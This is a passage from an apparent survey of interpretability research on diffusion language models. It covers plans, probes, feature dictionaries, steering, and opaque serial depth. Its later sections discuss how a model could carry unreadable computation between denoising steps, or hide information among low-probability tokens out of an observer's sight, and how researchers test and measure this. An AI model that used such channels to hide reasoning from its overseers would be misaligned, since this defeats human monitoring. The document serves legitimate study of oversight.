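The five models differ in size, training data and later tuning, and Trainin and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a test of diffusion itself. They report the models' scores but not the order in which the answers took shape, so a good result on Sudoku doesn't show that a model worked backwards. DiffusionGemma mostly doesn't work backwards on ordinary maths and code prompts.

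### Plans supplied from outside

Another way to study a model's planning is to give it a plan and see how much it improves. If LLaDA's early states already contained a good approach, a plan in the prompt should help little.

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable left-to-right model from Anthropic, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer. Each plan had a sentence on the approach and a few key facts. St Sauver put the plan in the prompt, where every position on the canvas could use it from step 1. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model of about LLaDA's size, received the same plans. The table shows LLaDA's result with the best type of plan for each benchmark.

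| Benchmark | LLaDA alone | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA alone | LLaMA with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| HumanEval | 37.2% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| MATH500 | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 49.6% |
| Countdown | 19.1% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |

St Sauver takes the larger gains on GSM8K and HumanEval as evidence of a coordination problem. A left-to-right model can build each sentence on the last, while a diffusion model has to start all parts of a solution at once with nothing to keep them consistent. To check whether LLaDA gained more on GSM8K only because it started lower, St Sauver also tested a compressed version of LLaMA that scored 73.2% without a plan. With a plan it scored 80.3%, a gain of 7.1 points compared with LLaDA's 11.6. However, the compressed model sometimes repeated itself, which may have lowered its score.

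The other two benchmarks don't fit this explanation well. LLaMA gained slightly more than LLaDA on MATH500 and exactly as much on Countdown. A good plan from a stronger model evidently helps either kind of model, so most of these gains aren't evidence that only diffusion models lack something.

The correct answer also appeared in 212 of the 1,319 GSM8K plans without being in the problem itself. In runs with 128-token answers, LLaDA scored 80.1% on problems whose plans did not contain the answer, compared with 69.0% on all problems when it worked without plans. Leaked answers therefore can't account for most of the gain, unless the problems without leaks were much easier than average.

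St Sauver then changed the plans to find out which parts of them LLaDA uses.

| Plan in the prompt | LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| Intact plan | 86.9% |
| Right approach, altered numbers | 74.5% |
| Wrong approach | 59.3% |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| The plan's words in random order | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |

The drop of 16.3 points with the wrong approach shows that the plan has a causal effect on the answer. St Sauver also concludes that LLaDA follows the approach but not the numbers, because altered numbers lowered the score by only 1.1 points compared with no plan. Compared with the intact plan, however, they lowered it by 12.4 points, which is more than the intact plan had raised it. With plans that described only the approach, LLaDA reached 85.7%, so it doesn't need numbers in a plan, but wrong ones make its answers worse.

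LLaDA's attention, the weight the network gives each token when it computes its predictions, shows that the plan matters most at the start. In ten problems, the plan made up 24% of the sequence but received 43% of the attention from the canvas at step 1, when the canvas contained only masks. By the last step, the plan's share had fallen to about 25%. Plans with the wrong approach also received extra attention early on, so the network did not filter out bad plans at this stage.

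In the test that bears most directly on unaided planning, LLaDA first wrote a plan for each GSM8K problem and then solved the problem with that plan in the prompt. It scored 74.9%, no better than without a plan. The plans may have been too poor to help, or redundant because LLaDA would have taken the same approach anyway, and the score can't distinguish these explanations. With plans written by LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaDA scored 74.0%, even though LLaMA solves more of these problems than LLaDA does. A model can therefore be good at solving problems and still write plans that don't help, and an unhelpful written plan is little evidence of what the model settles internally.

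Claude's plans raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K by 11.6 points, which could not have happened if LLaDA's early states reliably contained the best approach it could carry out. LLaDA may still settle early on an approach of its own, including a wrong one.

### Models with a separate planning stage

Israel, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Planned Diffusion*, built planning into the model by fine-tuning Dream to first write a short plan from left to right. The plan divides the answer into chunks and gives each one a topic of up to three words and an approximate length, such as "definition" and 30 tokens. The program then sets up a stretch of masks for each chunk, and the same model fills the chunks in parallel by diffusion. If a later chunk depends on an earlier one, the plan can make the program finish the earlier one first.

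Israel and colleagues built planned diffusion mainly for speed. On 805 instruction-following prompts, a judge model compared its answers with those of a left-to-right version of the same model, where a score of 50% means equal quality. Planned diffusion scored 49.2% and was 1.27 times as fast as the left-to-right version. Ordinary diffusion, at one token per step, scored 52.6% but took 25 times as long as the left-to-right version. A diffusion model can therefore write a coherent answer without a written plan if it has enough steps to coordinate the parts as it goes.

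The plan matters when the parts have to form at the same time. Israel and colleagues retrained the model without the topics, and its score fell from 46.7% to 23.3% in a comparison that used shorter training. Lengths alone were not enough to divide the material between the chunks. The topics settle that division before diffusion begins, which helps prevent the mixing seen in the city names from happening on a larger scale.

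The predicted lengths were useful too, since changing the chunks to 50% or 150% of their planned length lowered the quality. Such a plan has advantages for an observer over the early predictions of ordinary diffusion, because it consists of words, it exists before any of the content, and the diffusion stage can't change the size of a chunk. However, a three-word topic leaves most of the content open. The model also learned to write these plans from examples annotated by a Gemini model, so they are not a record of plans that Dream was already making.

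*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles in a model called STAR-LDM, where diffusion produces the plan and GPT-2 Large, an older left-to-right model, writes the text. The plan is a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. After reading the prompt, STAR-LDM starts with random numbers, refines them over 50 steps, and uses the result to guide GPT-2 Large as it writes.

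In a test with 200 short stories missing a final sentence, a judge model chose STAR-LDM's endings over those of the larger GPT-2 XL in more than 70% of comparisons for coherence and common sense. Its advantage in language quality was smaller. Lovelace and colleagues had also trained STAR-LDM on about 16 billion tokens of web text, which were not in the published GPT-2 models' training data, so the planning stage may not account for all of the improvement.

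The paper illustrates the plan's contribution with the opening "I went to the carnival and". The model received either the embedding of a particular continuation or pure noise, and the paper compares the probability of each word in that continuation under the two conditions. The embedding mainly raised the probability of content words such as "ring toss" and "gold fish". Because the embedding came from the actual continuation, the example shows that the writer can use a good plan, but it doesn't test how closely the model's own plans match what it goes on to write.

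Steering the plan is a better test of its effect. Lovelace and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise sentiment in unfinished plans and used it to steer the plans towards negative text. The finished passages became more negative, and at strong settings almost none were positive. These plans therefore affect the text and are at least partly readable, although reading them requires a tool because they are lists of numbers. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma have no designated place for a plan, so anyone looking for one has to search their ordinary activations.

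## What probes and feature dictionaries find in the hidden activations

If a diffusion model settles part of its text before any of the text is readable, its hidden activations should contain traces of this. At each position on the canvas, LLaDA's network passes a list of 4,096 numbers through 32 layers, each of which changes the list slightly. One pass over 256 positions produces more than 30 million numbers to search, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

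### How the tools work

A linear probe multiplies each number in a list of activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on activations with known labels, such as "noun" or "verb", and then test the probe on new activations. A probe this simple can't compute much, so if it succeeds, the activations already contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

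The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an earlier layer's activations, so it needs no training. But it gives sensible tokens only if the earlier layer represents words the same way the last layer does.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tinaz and colleagues used on an image model, builds a dictionary of features. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $h$, with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

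$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features for six layers each of Dream and LLaDA. One language model described the text that activates a feature, and a second used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The predictions were right 93% of the time for a feature that responds to mentions of the Internet of Things, but only 29% of the time for one labelled as responding to the letter "e", so the labels need checking.

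A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. If hard problems tend to have long prompts, for example, a probe that detects prompt length will predict wrong answers fairly well, even if the network doesn't use length to compute its answers. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers change the activations and see whether the text changes. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large enough change can spoil the text.

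### Word classes and exact words

Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, used probes to look for a word's general category and the exact word at every step of a run. Lu took passages of 10 to 25 tokens from Wikipedia, masked 40% of each, and had LLaDA fill the gaps in 32 steps. Lu trained the probes on 1,000 passages and tested them on the last layer's activations at the masked positions of 200 others. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

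| What the probe reads | Accuracy at step 1 | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad category, such as name or number | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

The table supports the claim that coarse information is easier to read than exact words throughout, which is weaker than Lu's conclusion that it is recoverable earlier. All three curves are almost flat and rise by about the same amount, so the word class does not emerge before the word. The 2.3-point rise for part of speech is smaller than the variation between repetitions. When Lu trained a separate probe for each step, the exact-token probe did best at step 1.

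Little could emerge in this set-up, because LLaDA was given 60% of each passage from the start. Each passage had only about nine gaps, and the sampler fills each gap once, so more than 20 of the 32 steps filled no gaps. The average step at which LLaDA's top predictions stopped changing ranged from 4 for numbers to 6 for punctuation. An outline would have to form while the canvas was blank or nearly blank, and it never was in these runs.

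The exact-token figures also underestimate what the activations contain. A third of the test tokens never occurred in the probe's training data, so the probe could not predict them. LLaDA's own predictions were much more accurate. At the end of the run, their average probability was roughly 84%, about 41 points above their accuracy, which implies that a little over 40% matched the original word. The network's output layer could evidently recover words that the probe could not, even though both used activations from the last layer. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

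The same figures are another reason to be cautious about confidence at late steps. At step 1, LLaDA's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 points. It later became overconfident, probably because the network receives the tokens it has already written as input and predicts them again with near certainty, whether or not they were right.

### Masking words again

Lu also turned 20% of the filled gaps back into masks at a chosen step, let the run continue, and measured how many fewer tokens matched the original passage at the end. The loss was about 1 point when Lu did this at step 1 and peaked at about 11 points between steps 16 and 19. Lu concludes that states in the middle of a run are the most sensitive to intervention.

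Part of this pattern comes from the procedure. Few gaps are filled in the first steps, so re-masking 20% of the filled positions removes fewer words than it does later. The size of the peak is also odd. Nearly all of the loss, 10.92 of 10.96 points, was at the re-masked positions. If a little over 40% of LLaDA's predictions were right, getting a random fifth of them wrong would lower accuracy by about 9 points. The measured loss is at least that large, so LLaDA recovered hardly any of these words, although it had more context than when it first wrote them. The resumed runs may not have filled all the gaps, in which case the peak is not a sign of a sensitive stage.

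The small early losses are more informative. At step 3, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, but 3.0 of these were at positions that Lu had not altered. The first words LLaDA writes therefore affect which words it writes elsewhere. By the middle of the run, this effect on other positions had practically vanished. LLaDA's sampler guarantees most of this decline, since it does not revise tokens already in place.

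### Whether the answer will be correct

Researchers can also use probes to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) ran LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps on four tasks: JSON output, GSM8K, short Python programs and multiple-choice science questions. At seven points in each run, they averaged the activations within each quarter of the canvas and trained probes on these averages to predict correctness. They also trained a probe to predict the diffusion models' results using only activations at the end of the prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right model from which Dream descends. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

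| Task | LLaDA, step 1 | LLaDA, best step | Dream, step 1 | Dream, best step | Qwen, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Python | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Science | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The last column shows that a model that will not write the answer provides almost the same signal from the prompt as the one found at step 1. Chiu and Liu therefore attribute most of the step 1 signal to the difficulty of the prompt rather than to foresight. They also tested whether an early reading could pick the best of several runs. For each JSON prompt, they started five runs, scored them at step 2, and finished only the one with the highest score. This gave no improvement, but it was a hard test because the canvas had only about two tokens by then and the five runs had barely begun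 to differ.

The later rise is harder to explain by difficulty, since the prompt doesn't change during a run. On GSM8K the signal grew gradually. For Dream on science questions it stayed near 0.61 until the last step and then jumped to 0.71, too late to be useful as a forecast. Some of the growth must come from the text itself, because a probe at step 65 reads activations from a half-written answer. Simple features of the finished text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness less well than the probes in seven of the eight task-model combinations, so the probes detected something beyond these features.

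Chiu and Liu describe this accumulation as unique to diffusion models, but they probed Qwen, their comparison model, only before it had generated any text. A left-to-right model also has new activations after every token, so the fair comparison would be with a probe applied halfway through its answer.

In six of the eight combinations, probes predicted whether an output would be longer than the median better than they predicted whether it would be correct, scoring up to 0.99 on length. When Chiu and Liu compared only outputs of similar length, the correctness probes still scored between 0.72 and 0.87. The signal is modest in practice. When LLaDA's probes were used to decide which GSM8K runs to abandon, they classified 73.5% of problems correctly, compared with 66.3% from assuming that every answer would be right. On the science questions, the advantage was only 1.4 points for each model.

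Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, removed the influence of difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same programming problem. Their probe uses the difference between the average activations of attempts that passed the tests and those that failed,

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{pass}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{fail}),$$

and scores a new attempt by how far its activations lie in the direction of $v$. Across six diffusion models, the best AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81. To check that the probe was not just recognising tidy code, they made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and asked it to tell the versions that still passed from those that no longer did. It scored 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of changed programs. These results show that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that it appears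 early, because in their main tests on DiffuCoder-7B, Miglani and colleagues read the activations at the last step.

For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the model's own certainty about its tokens scored 0.838, a negligible difference on only 19 problems. Chiu and Liu found a clear advantage for probes. For Dream on GSM8K, for example, the probe scored 0.82 and confidence scored about 0.65. The results are compatible because Chiu and Liu compared different problems with each other, which helps a probe that recognises hard prompts. They also measured confidence only at positions that were still masked, whereas Miglani and colleagues' best confidence score covered the finished tokens. On this evidence, a monitor that can see the finished program's token probabilities would gain little from the activations.

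### Editing the correctness signal

Since $v$ is a direction in the activations, Miglani and colleagues could also add it to them while DiffuCoder was writing. They added $v$ at one layer in every denoising step, scaled to 40% of the typical size of an activation. The table shows how many of 30 programs passed their tests.

| Change to the activations | Passed | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
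| Towards "pass" | 14 | 24 |
| Towards "fail" | 5 | 16 |
| Random direction | 15 | 22 |
| Towards "pass", masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Towards "fail", masked positions only | 10 | 21 |

The push towards "fail" did far more damage than a random push of the same size, so this direction plays some role in the network. But the push towards "pass" repaired nothing. In an earlier experiment with similar results, 43.3% of programs passed without a push, 42.9% with random pushes, 38.8% with a push towards "pass" and 29.8% with one towards "fail".

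Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair a program. One failing program needs a different loop condition and another a missing line, and a single direction averaged over both contains neither correction. Later layers may also cancel out the change. The paper's experiments with random noise support the view that the probe reads a by-product. Moderate noise made correctness harder to read, but the share of DiffuCoder's programs that passed stayed about the same. If the programs depended on the signal in the form that the probe reads, fewer should have passed.

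They then optimised a new direction to make known correct programs more probable. With it, only 9 of the 30 programs compiled and only 5 passed. The samples are small and come from one model, but the results are consistent. So far, an observer can use the activations to estimate whether a program is correct, but not to make it correct.

### Topic, sentiment and style

Broader properties are easier to change. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained feature dictionaries on LLaDA, Dream and two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each). They chose the features that best separated sports news from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing. Then they had the models generate text, kept the samples in which a classifier clearly detected the property, and recorded how the average activity of these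 features grew during generation. The table shows the results for the deepest layer they studied.

| Model | When the features grew |
|---|---|
| MDLM | Topic: half of the growth within 2% of the run, 71% within the first eighth. Sentiment: half within 23% |
| SEDD | Topic: 75% within the first eighth |
| LLaDA | Sentiment: about 72% within the first eighth. Topic and style: 27% to 35% |
| Dream | Topic, sentiment and style: all growth in the last quarter |

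The order in which topic and sentiment settle varies between models. Zhou and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which topic settles first, but this holds only for MDLM. The order is reversed in LLaDA, and Dream shows no clear order. They suggest that Dream inherited its tendency to settle late from the left-to-right model it was built from. Their measure may exaggerate this tendency because it counts increases in feature activity and treats every decrease as zero. Features that first became less active and then recovered would seem to appear only at the end.

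The MDLM result comes close to an outline of content. MDLM generated these texts without a prompt, so an early sign of sports or business must come from the run itself. But 2% of MDLM's 1,024 steps is about 20 steps. If it wrote roughly one token per step, the canvas already contained about 20 tokens, and a word such as "striker" would reveal the topic without a feature dictionary. The growth curves also don't measure how well an observer could forecast the topic of a single text. Such a forecast would require early activity to differ between texts that ended up about sports and texts that ended up about business.

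The steering experiments show that these features can affect the output. Zhou and colleagues increased the activity of 20 features for a property, either equally at every step or mainly during the steps when the features normally grow. In the table, "property" is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the desired topic, sentiment or style. Text quality is measured by perplexity for the small models (lower is better) and by a judge model's fluency score from 1 to 5 for the others (higher is better).

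| Model | Property: no push | Equal push | Timed push | Quality: no push | Equal push | Timed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% | 90% | 89% | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 33% | 98% | 89% | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| LLaDA | 35% | 95% | 85% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 31% | 99.5% | 99% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

Steering works, but it reduces fluency, especially in Dream. When the prompt asked for the property instead, Dream's fluency score was 3.57, but its property score rose only to 54%.

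The timing of the push also matters, for a reason that a simplified calculation by Zhou and colleagues makes clear. Suppose a unit of push at step $t$ strengthens the property by $s_t$, and the damage to the text is $\tfrac{1}{2}c_t$ times the square of the push. For a fixed amount of damage, the best schedule makes the push at each step proportional to $r_t = s_t/c_t$, the gain relative to the cost. Its total effect $E^*$, compared with the effect $E_{\text{equal}}$ of an equal push at every step, is

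$$\frac{E^*}{E_{\text{equal}}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t \cdot \sum_t c_t r_t^2}}{\sum_t c_t r_t}.$$

If a push does equal damage at each of a run's four steps and only the first step responds, the ratio is 2, so the timed push has twice the effect for the same damage. If all four steps respond equally, timing makes no difference.

Nobody can observe $s_t$ directly, so Zhou and colleagues used feature growth as a stand-in. The calculation predicts that properties with more concentrated growth should benefit more from timing. The three properties followed the predicted order in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. Any one model would match by chance one time in six, but three matches are fairly good evidence that feature growth marks the steps when a text can still be influenced. Applying a push of the same strength at the wrong time would test this more directly.

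Topic may be easier to steer than correctness because many words can make a text more about sport, whereas fixing a faulty loop condition in a program takes a particular change in a particular place.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that steering works better in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones. They added single features from their dictionaries while each model continued a neutral opening such as "Studies indicate that", and combined the gain in the desired concept and the change in fluency into one score. At the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream scored up to 0.38 and the left-to-right model Qwen scored −0.02. At one of the middle layers, Qwen scored higher, with 0.14 against 0.11. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they added the feature at every position in Dream's sequence in each of 30 steps. Dream therefore computed each word many times with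 the feature added, including words it had already written.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also followed the features through Dream's solutions to 800 GSM8K problems, written one token per step. In the two orders where Dream wrote the most certain tokens first, the features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled before the word appeared. In random order they changed less. Dream solved 56% to 59% of the problems with the certainty-based orders and 8% with random order. The researchers suspect that the feature changes and accuracy are connected, but three orders are too few to establish this. Nor can we tell from the features settling whether they match the word that eventually appears.

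### Layer by layer

A direct way to look for the coming text is to apply the logit lens at each layer and compare the decoded tokens with the finished answer. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaDA in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using ten GSM8K problems with 128-token answers and 64 steps. Hardly any tokens decoded from the early layers matched the finished answer, but many more from the late layers did. This held for masked positions as well as filled ones, so the late layers were not merely repeating visible words.

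The change from layer to layer is gradual. Neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The early layers may still do a lot despite their low readability. Zhong and colleagues removed layers from LLaDA and had it try the same ten problems, of which it normally solved seven.

| Layers removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
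| None | 7 of 10 |
| Any one layer (average) | 6.1 of 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 of 10 |
| 15 to 18 | 3 of 10 |
| 29 to 32 | 1 of 10 |

The model needs its first four layers, but almost nothing can be read from them with the lens. They may prepare information that later layers turn into words, in a form unlike the one the output layer decodes. With only ten problems, the exact numbers mean little, but a drop from seven to zero is hard to explain by chance.

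Engels and colleagues had trouble reading DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers with the logit lens. Intermediate layers are also hard to read this way in LLaDA, which was trained as a diffusion model from the start, so the difficulty need not come from DiffusionGemma's random tokens or its self-conditioning.

### When a left-to-right model becomes a diffusion model

Dream and DiffusionGemma were both converted from left-to-right models, which researchers have many more tools to study. Whether those tools still work after the conversion depends on how much of the original model's mechanisms remain. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with their respective diffusion versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. For each task, the paper estimates how much each connection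 between the network's components contributes to the answer, and calls the 1,000 most important connections the circuit.

A model can solve two of the tasks from the preceding text: working out which of two people receives something in a short story, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two tasks were Countdown and filling in a missing passage between two given ones. The table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 connections the two versions share, calculated from the reported overlaps, and the circuit's average layer.

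| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing passage | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

When Kong and colleagues disabled the connections that Dream still shares with Qwen, accuracy on the story task fell to 28.1%. It stayed at about 92% when they disabled the same number of other connections. On Countdown, Dream uses almost none of Qwen's circuit, and most of the important connections have moved to the first few layers.

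Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old circuits where reading from left to right is enough, and replaces them where a task requires looking ahead. The move to earlier layers fits this conclusion in both pairs of models. The number of shared connections fits less well, because Dream shares more of them with Qwen for the missing passage than for the story. The diffusion models also ran for one step on the first two tasks and for as many steps as tokens on the others, so some of the shift may come from running the model repeatedly on a partly masked canvas.

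If computation on lookahead tasks does move to the early layers, the logit lens will be least useful in the layers most likely to contain a plan. Trained probes could still work there, but in Chiu and Liu's results the early layers were not consistently the best ones to probe. In Dream, the best layer for predicting correct JSON moved down to layers 4 to 7 from step 33 onwards, but for GSM8K, Python and science questions it stayed in the middle or upper layers. Their probes predicted whether the result would be correct, and the layers that best predict this may not be the ones that compute the result.

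Dictionaries mostly still work after a less drastic change to the model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained dictionaries on the basic version of Dream and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. At five of the six layers, they worked about as well as dictionaries trained on the instruction-following version, and they fit clearly worse only at the deepest layer. However, both versions of Dream are diffusion models, so this result can't show that a probe or dictionary made for Gemma 4 would also work on DiffusionGemma.

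## Whether anything unreadable passes between denoising steps

In a left-to-right model, the results of the last layers can get back to the first layers only as a written token. In DiffusionGemma, they can also get back through a self-conditioning vector, which the model passes from one denoising step to the next for each position. If nobody can read these vectors, up to 48 passes of the network could form one long hidden computation.

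### Measuring hidden computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how long such a computation could be. They break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results.

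Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply the activation function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
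| Whole network | | 9 |

If a program ran this network three times and fed each result into the next run, the chain would have a depth of 27. But if an observer could read the results between runs, the longest unreadable stretch would still be 9. That stretch is the opaque serial depth. Formally, it is

$$\max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $u$ is any readable point in the computation, $C$ is any circuit that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The circuit must not be too large for the size of the network. Without this limit, a giant lookup table could replace almost any computation and make it seem shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually not feasible, so published figures are upper bounds.

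For Gemma 3 1B, a small left-to-right model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. The number of unreadable passes matters far more than the length of the text. Doubling the length adds only 8 to the bound, while running the network a second time on an unreadable result would roughly double it.

### Two figures for one model

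Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma and of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on, for texts of about 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

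The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. Engels and colleagues note that the model typically stops after 12 to 16, which proportionally reduces the depth to about 7 to 10 times Gemma 4's. The chain also ends with each canvas, and only finished tokens pass to the next one.

The ratio of 28.6 is lower than one would expect from a chain of 48 passes, possibly because the software that produced the figures counts a sorting operation used only for efficiency. According to Engels and colleagues, this sort doesn't contribute to the real depth. It grows with the number of tokens, so it probably inflates the figure for a pass over 256,000 tokens more than the figure for a pass over a 256-token canvas. Under their formula, which leaves out the sort, the unreadable case is deeper by a factor of roughly the number of steps.

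All of these figures describe how much hidden serial work a design allows, not how much a model does.

### Who decides what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a state is readable. One is to check whether an observer can answer questions about the computation from the state alone. The other is to look at what training optimised the state for. If training optimised it to imitate human text, its words should mean roughly what they appear to mean.

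Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the intermediate text of diffusion models readable by the second standard. Training usually applies a single denoising step and compares the result with real text, so it doesn't reward the network for putting information in the intermediate text that helps later steps but that people can't read. If training ran several steps before that comparison, the intermediate results would also be optimised to help later steps, in whatever form worked best. They also consider probability-weighted blends of word embeddings readable, as long as the training stays the same.

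Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reject that extension. Under their rules, a readable state may contain only tokens whose meanings come from training on material that people can understand. A blend of several embeddings doesn't qualify, because it never occurs in ordinary text. DiffusionGemma therefore has a high depth on their measure, while LLaDA and Dream, which pass on only tokens and masks, have a low one. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge the evidence from Engels and colleagues that the vectors are often understandable. But they doubt that this kind of analysis can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they predict that it will work less well in larger models.

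This disagreement comes partly from a difference in purpose. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that can classify a design before anyone trains a model with it. Once a model exists, experiments on its vectors are better evidence about that model than a general rule is.

Even when the depth is low, an observer may not understand the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". An observer can read both drafts and tell that the model's best guess changed, but not why.

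### Cutting the vectors down to a few words

The program computes each self-conditioning vector from the provisional predictions, so the vector contains no information that isn't in them. But the predictions for one position consist of 262,144 probabilities, and a network could in principle store information in the pattern of tiny probabilities among thousands of unrelated tokens, where no reader would notice it.

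To test whether DiffusionGemma depends on anything of this kind, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from only the most probable tokens. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at a position and $e_v$ is its embedding, the normal vector is

$$S = \sum_{v} p(v)\, e_v .$$

The restricted version keeps a small set $K$ of top tokens and flattens the rest of the vocabulary $V$:

$$S' = \sum_{v \in K} p(v)\, e_v + \frac{1 - \sum_{v \in K} p(v)}{|V| - |K|} \sum_{v \notin K} e_v .$$

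Suppose the predictions at a position are 60% "harbour", 30% "weather", 2% "storm" and 8% for all other tokens combined. If $K$ contains every token with a probability of at least 3%, "harbour" and "weather" keep their exact probabilities. The remaining 10% is divided equally among the other 262,142 tokens, so "storm" drops from 2% to about 0.00004%, the same probability as every other discarded token.

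Engels and colleagues applied this change at every position and step, and tested the model on benchmarks of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The model matched its normal scores when they kept only the top eight tokens at each position, and also when they kept only tokens above 3%. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark results don't depend on a code hidden among unlikely tokens. The test is somewhat harsh, because a uniform spread over the discarded tokens is unlike the network's usual inputs and could itself hurt performance. If the intermediate states count as readable on this basis, the depth falls by a factor of 26, from 608,016 to 23,571.

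Strictly speaking, that reduction applies only to the restricted model, because the normal one still passes on the full blend. Information that doesn't change a benchmark score could still affect the wording of an answer, or help with a problem too rare to show up in the average. A developer who wanted to rule this out could run the model with the restriction always on, apparently with little loss of quality.

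The restriction also doesn't change the exact probabilities of the tokens it keeps. A network could respond to the slight difference between a blend of 60% "harbour" and 30% "weather" and one of 61% and 29%. An observer would see these numbers but have no reason to attach meaning to the last digit.

Reading the surviving tokens is feasible but laborious. With eight candidates at each of 256 positions over 12 steps, there are about 25,000 tokens to read for a text of at most 256 tokens.

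### What the surviving candidates are

A short list of words is helpful to an observer only if the words make sense in context. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the candidates with the text that the model finally wrote. They used 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let the model write up to 1,024 tokens for each, with all 48 steps on every canvas. They put each candidate in the first of these categories that fitted:

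1. It is the final token at its own position.
2. It is the final token at a position up to ten places to the left or right.
3. It is similar to the final token at its own position, meaning that it is among that token's 50 nearest neighbours in the embeddings of a related Gemma model.
4. It is similar in the same sense to the final token at a nearby position.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

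With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of candidates fell into the first four categories even in the earliest steps. (The chart's caption gives the threshold as 0.3, probably a misprint for the 0.03 in the text.) With the top eight tokens, many more candidates fell outside those categories, especially in late steps. By then the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Scores also stayed the same under the 3% rule, which suggests that these extra tokens aren't needed.

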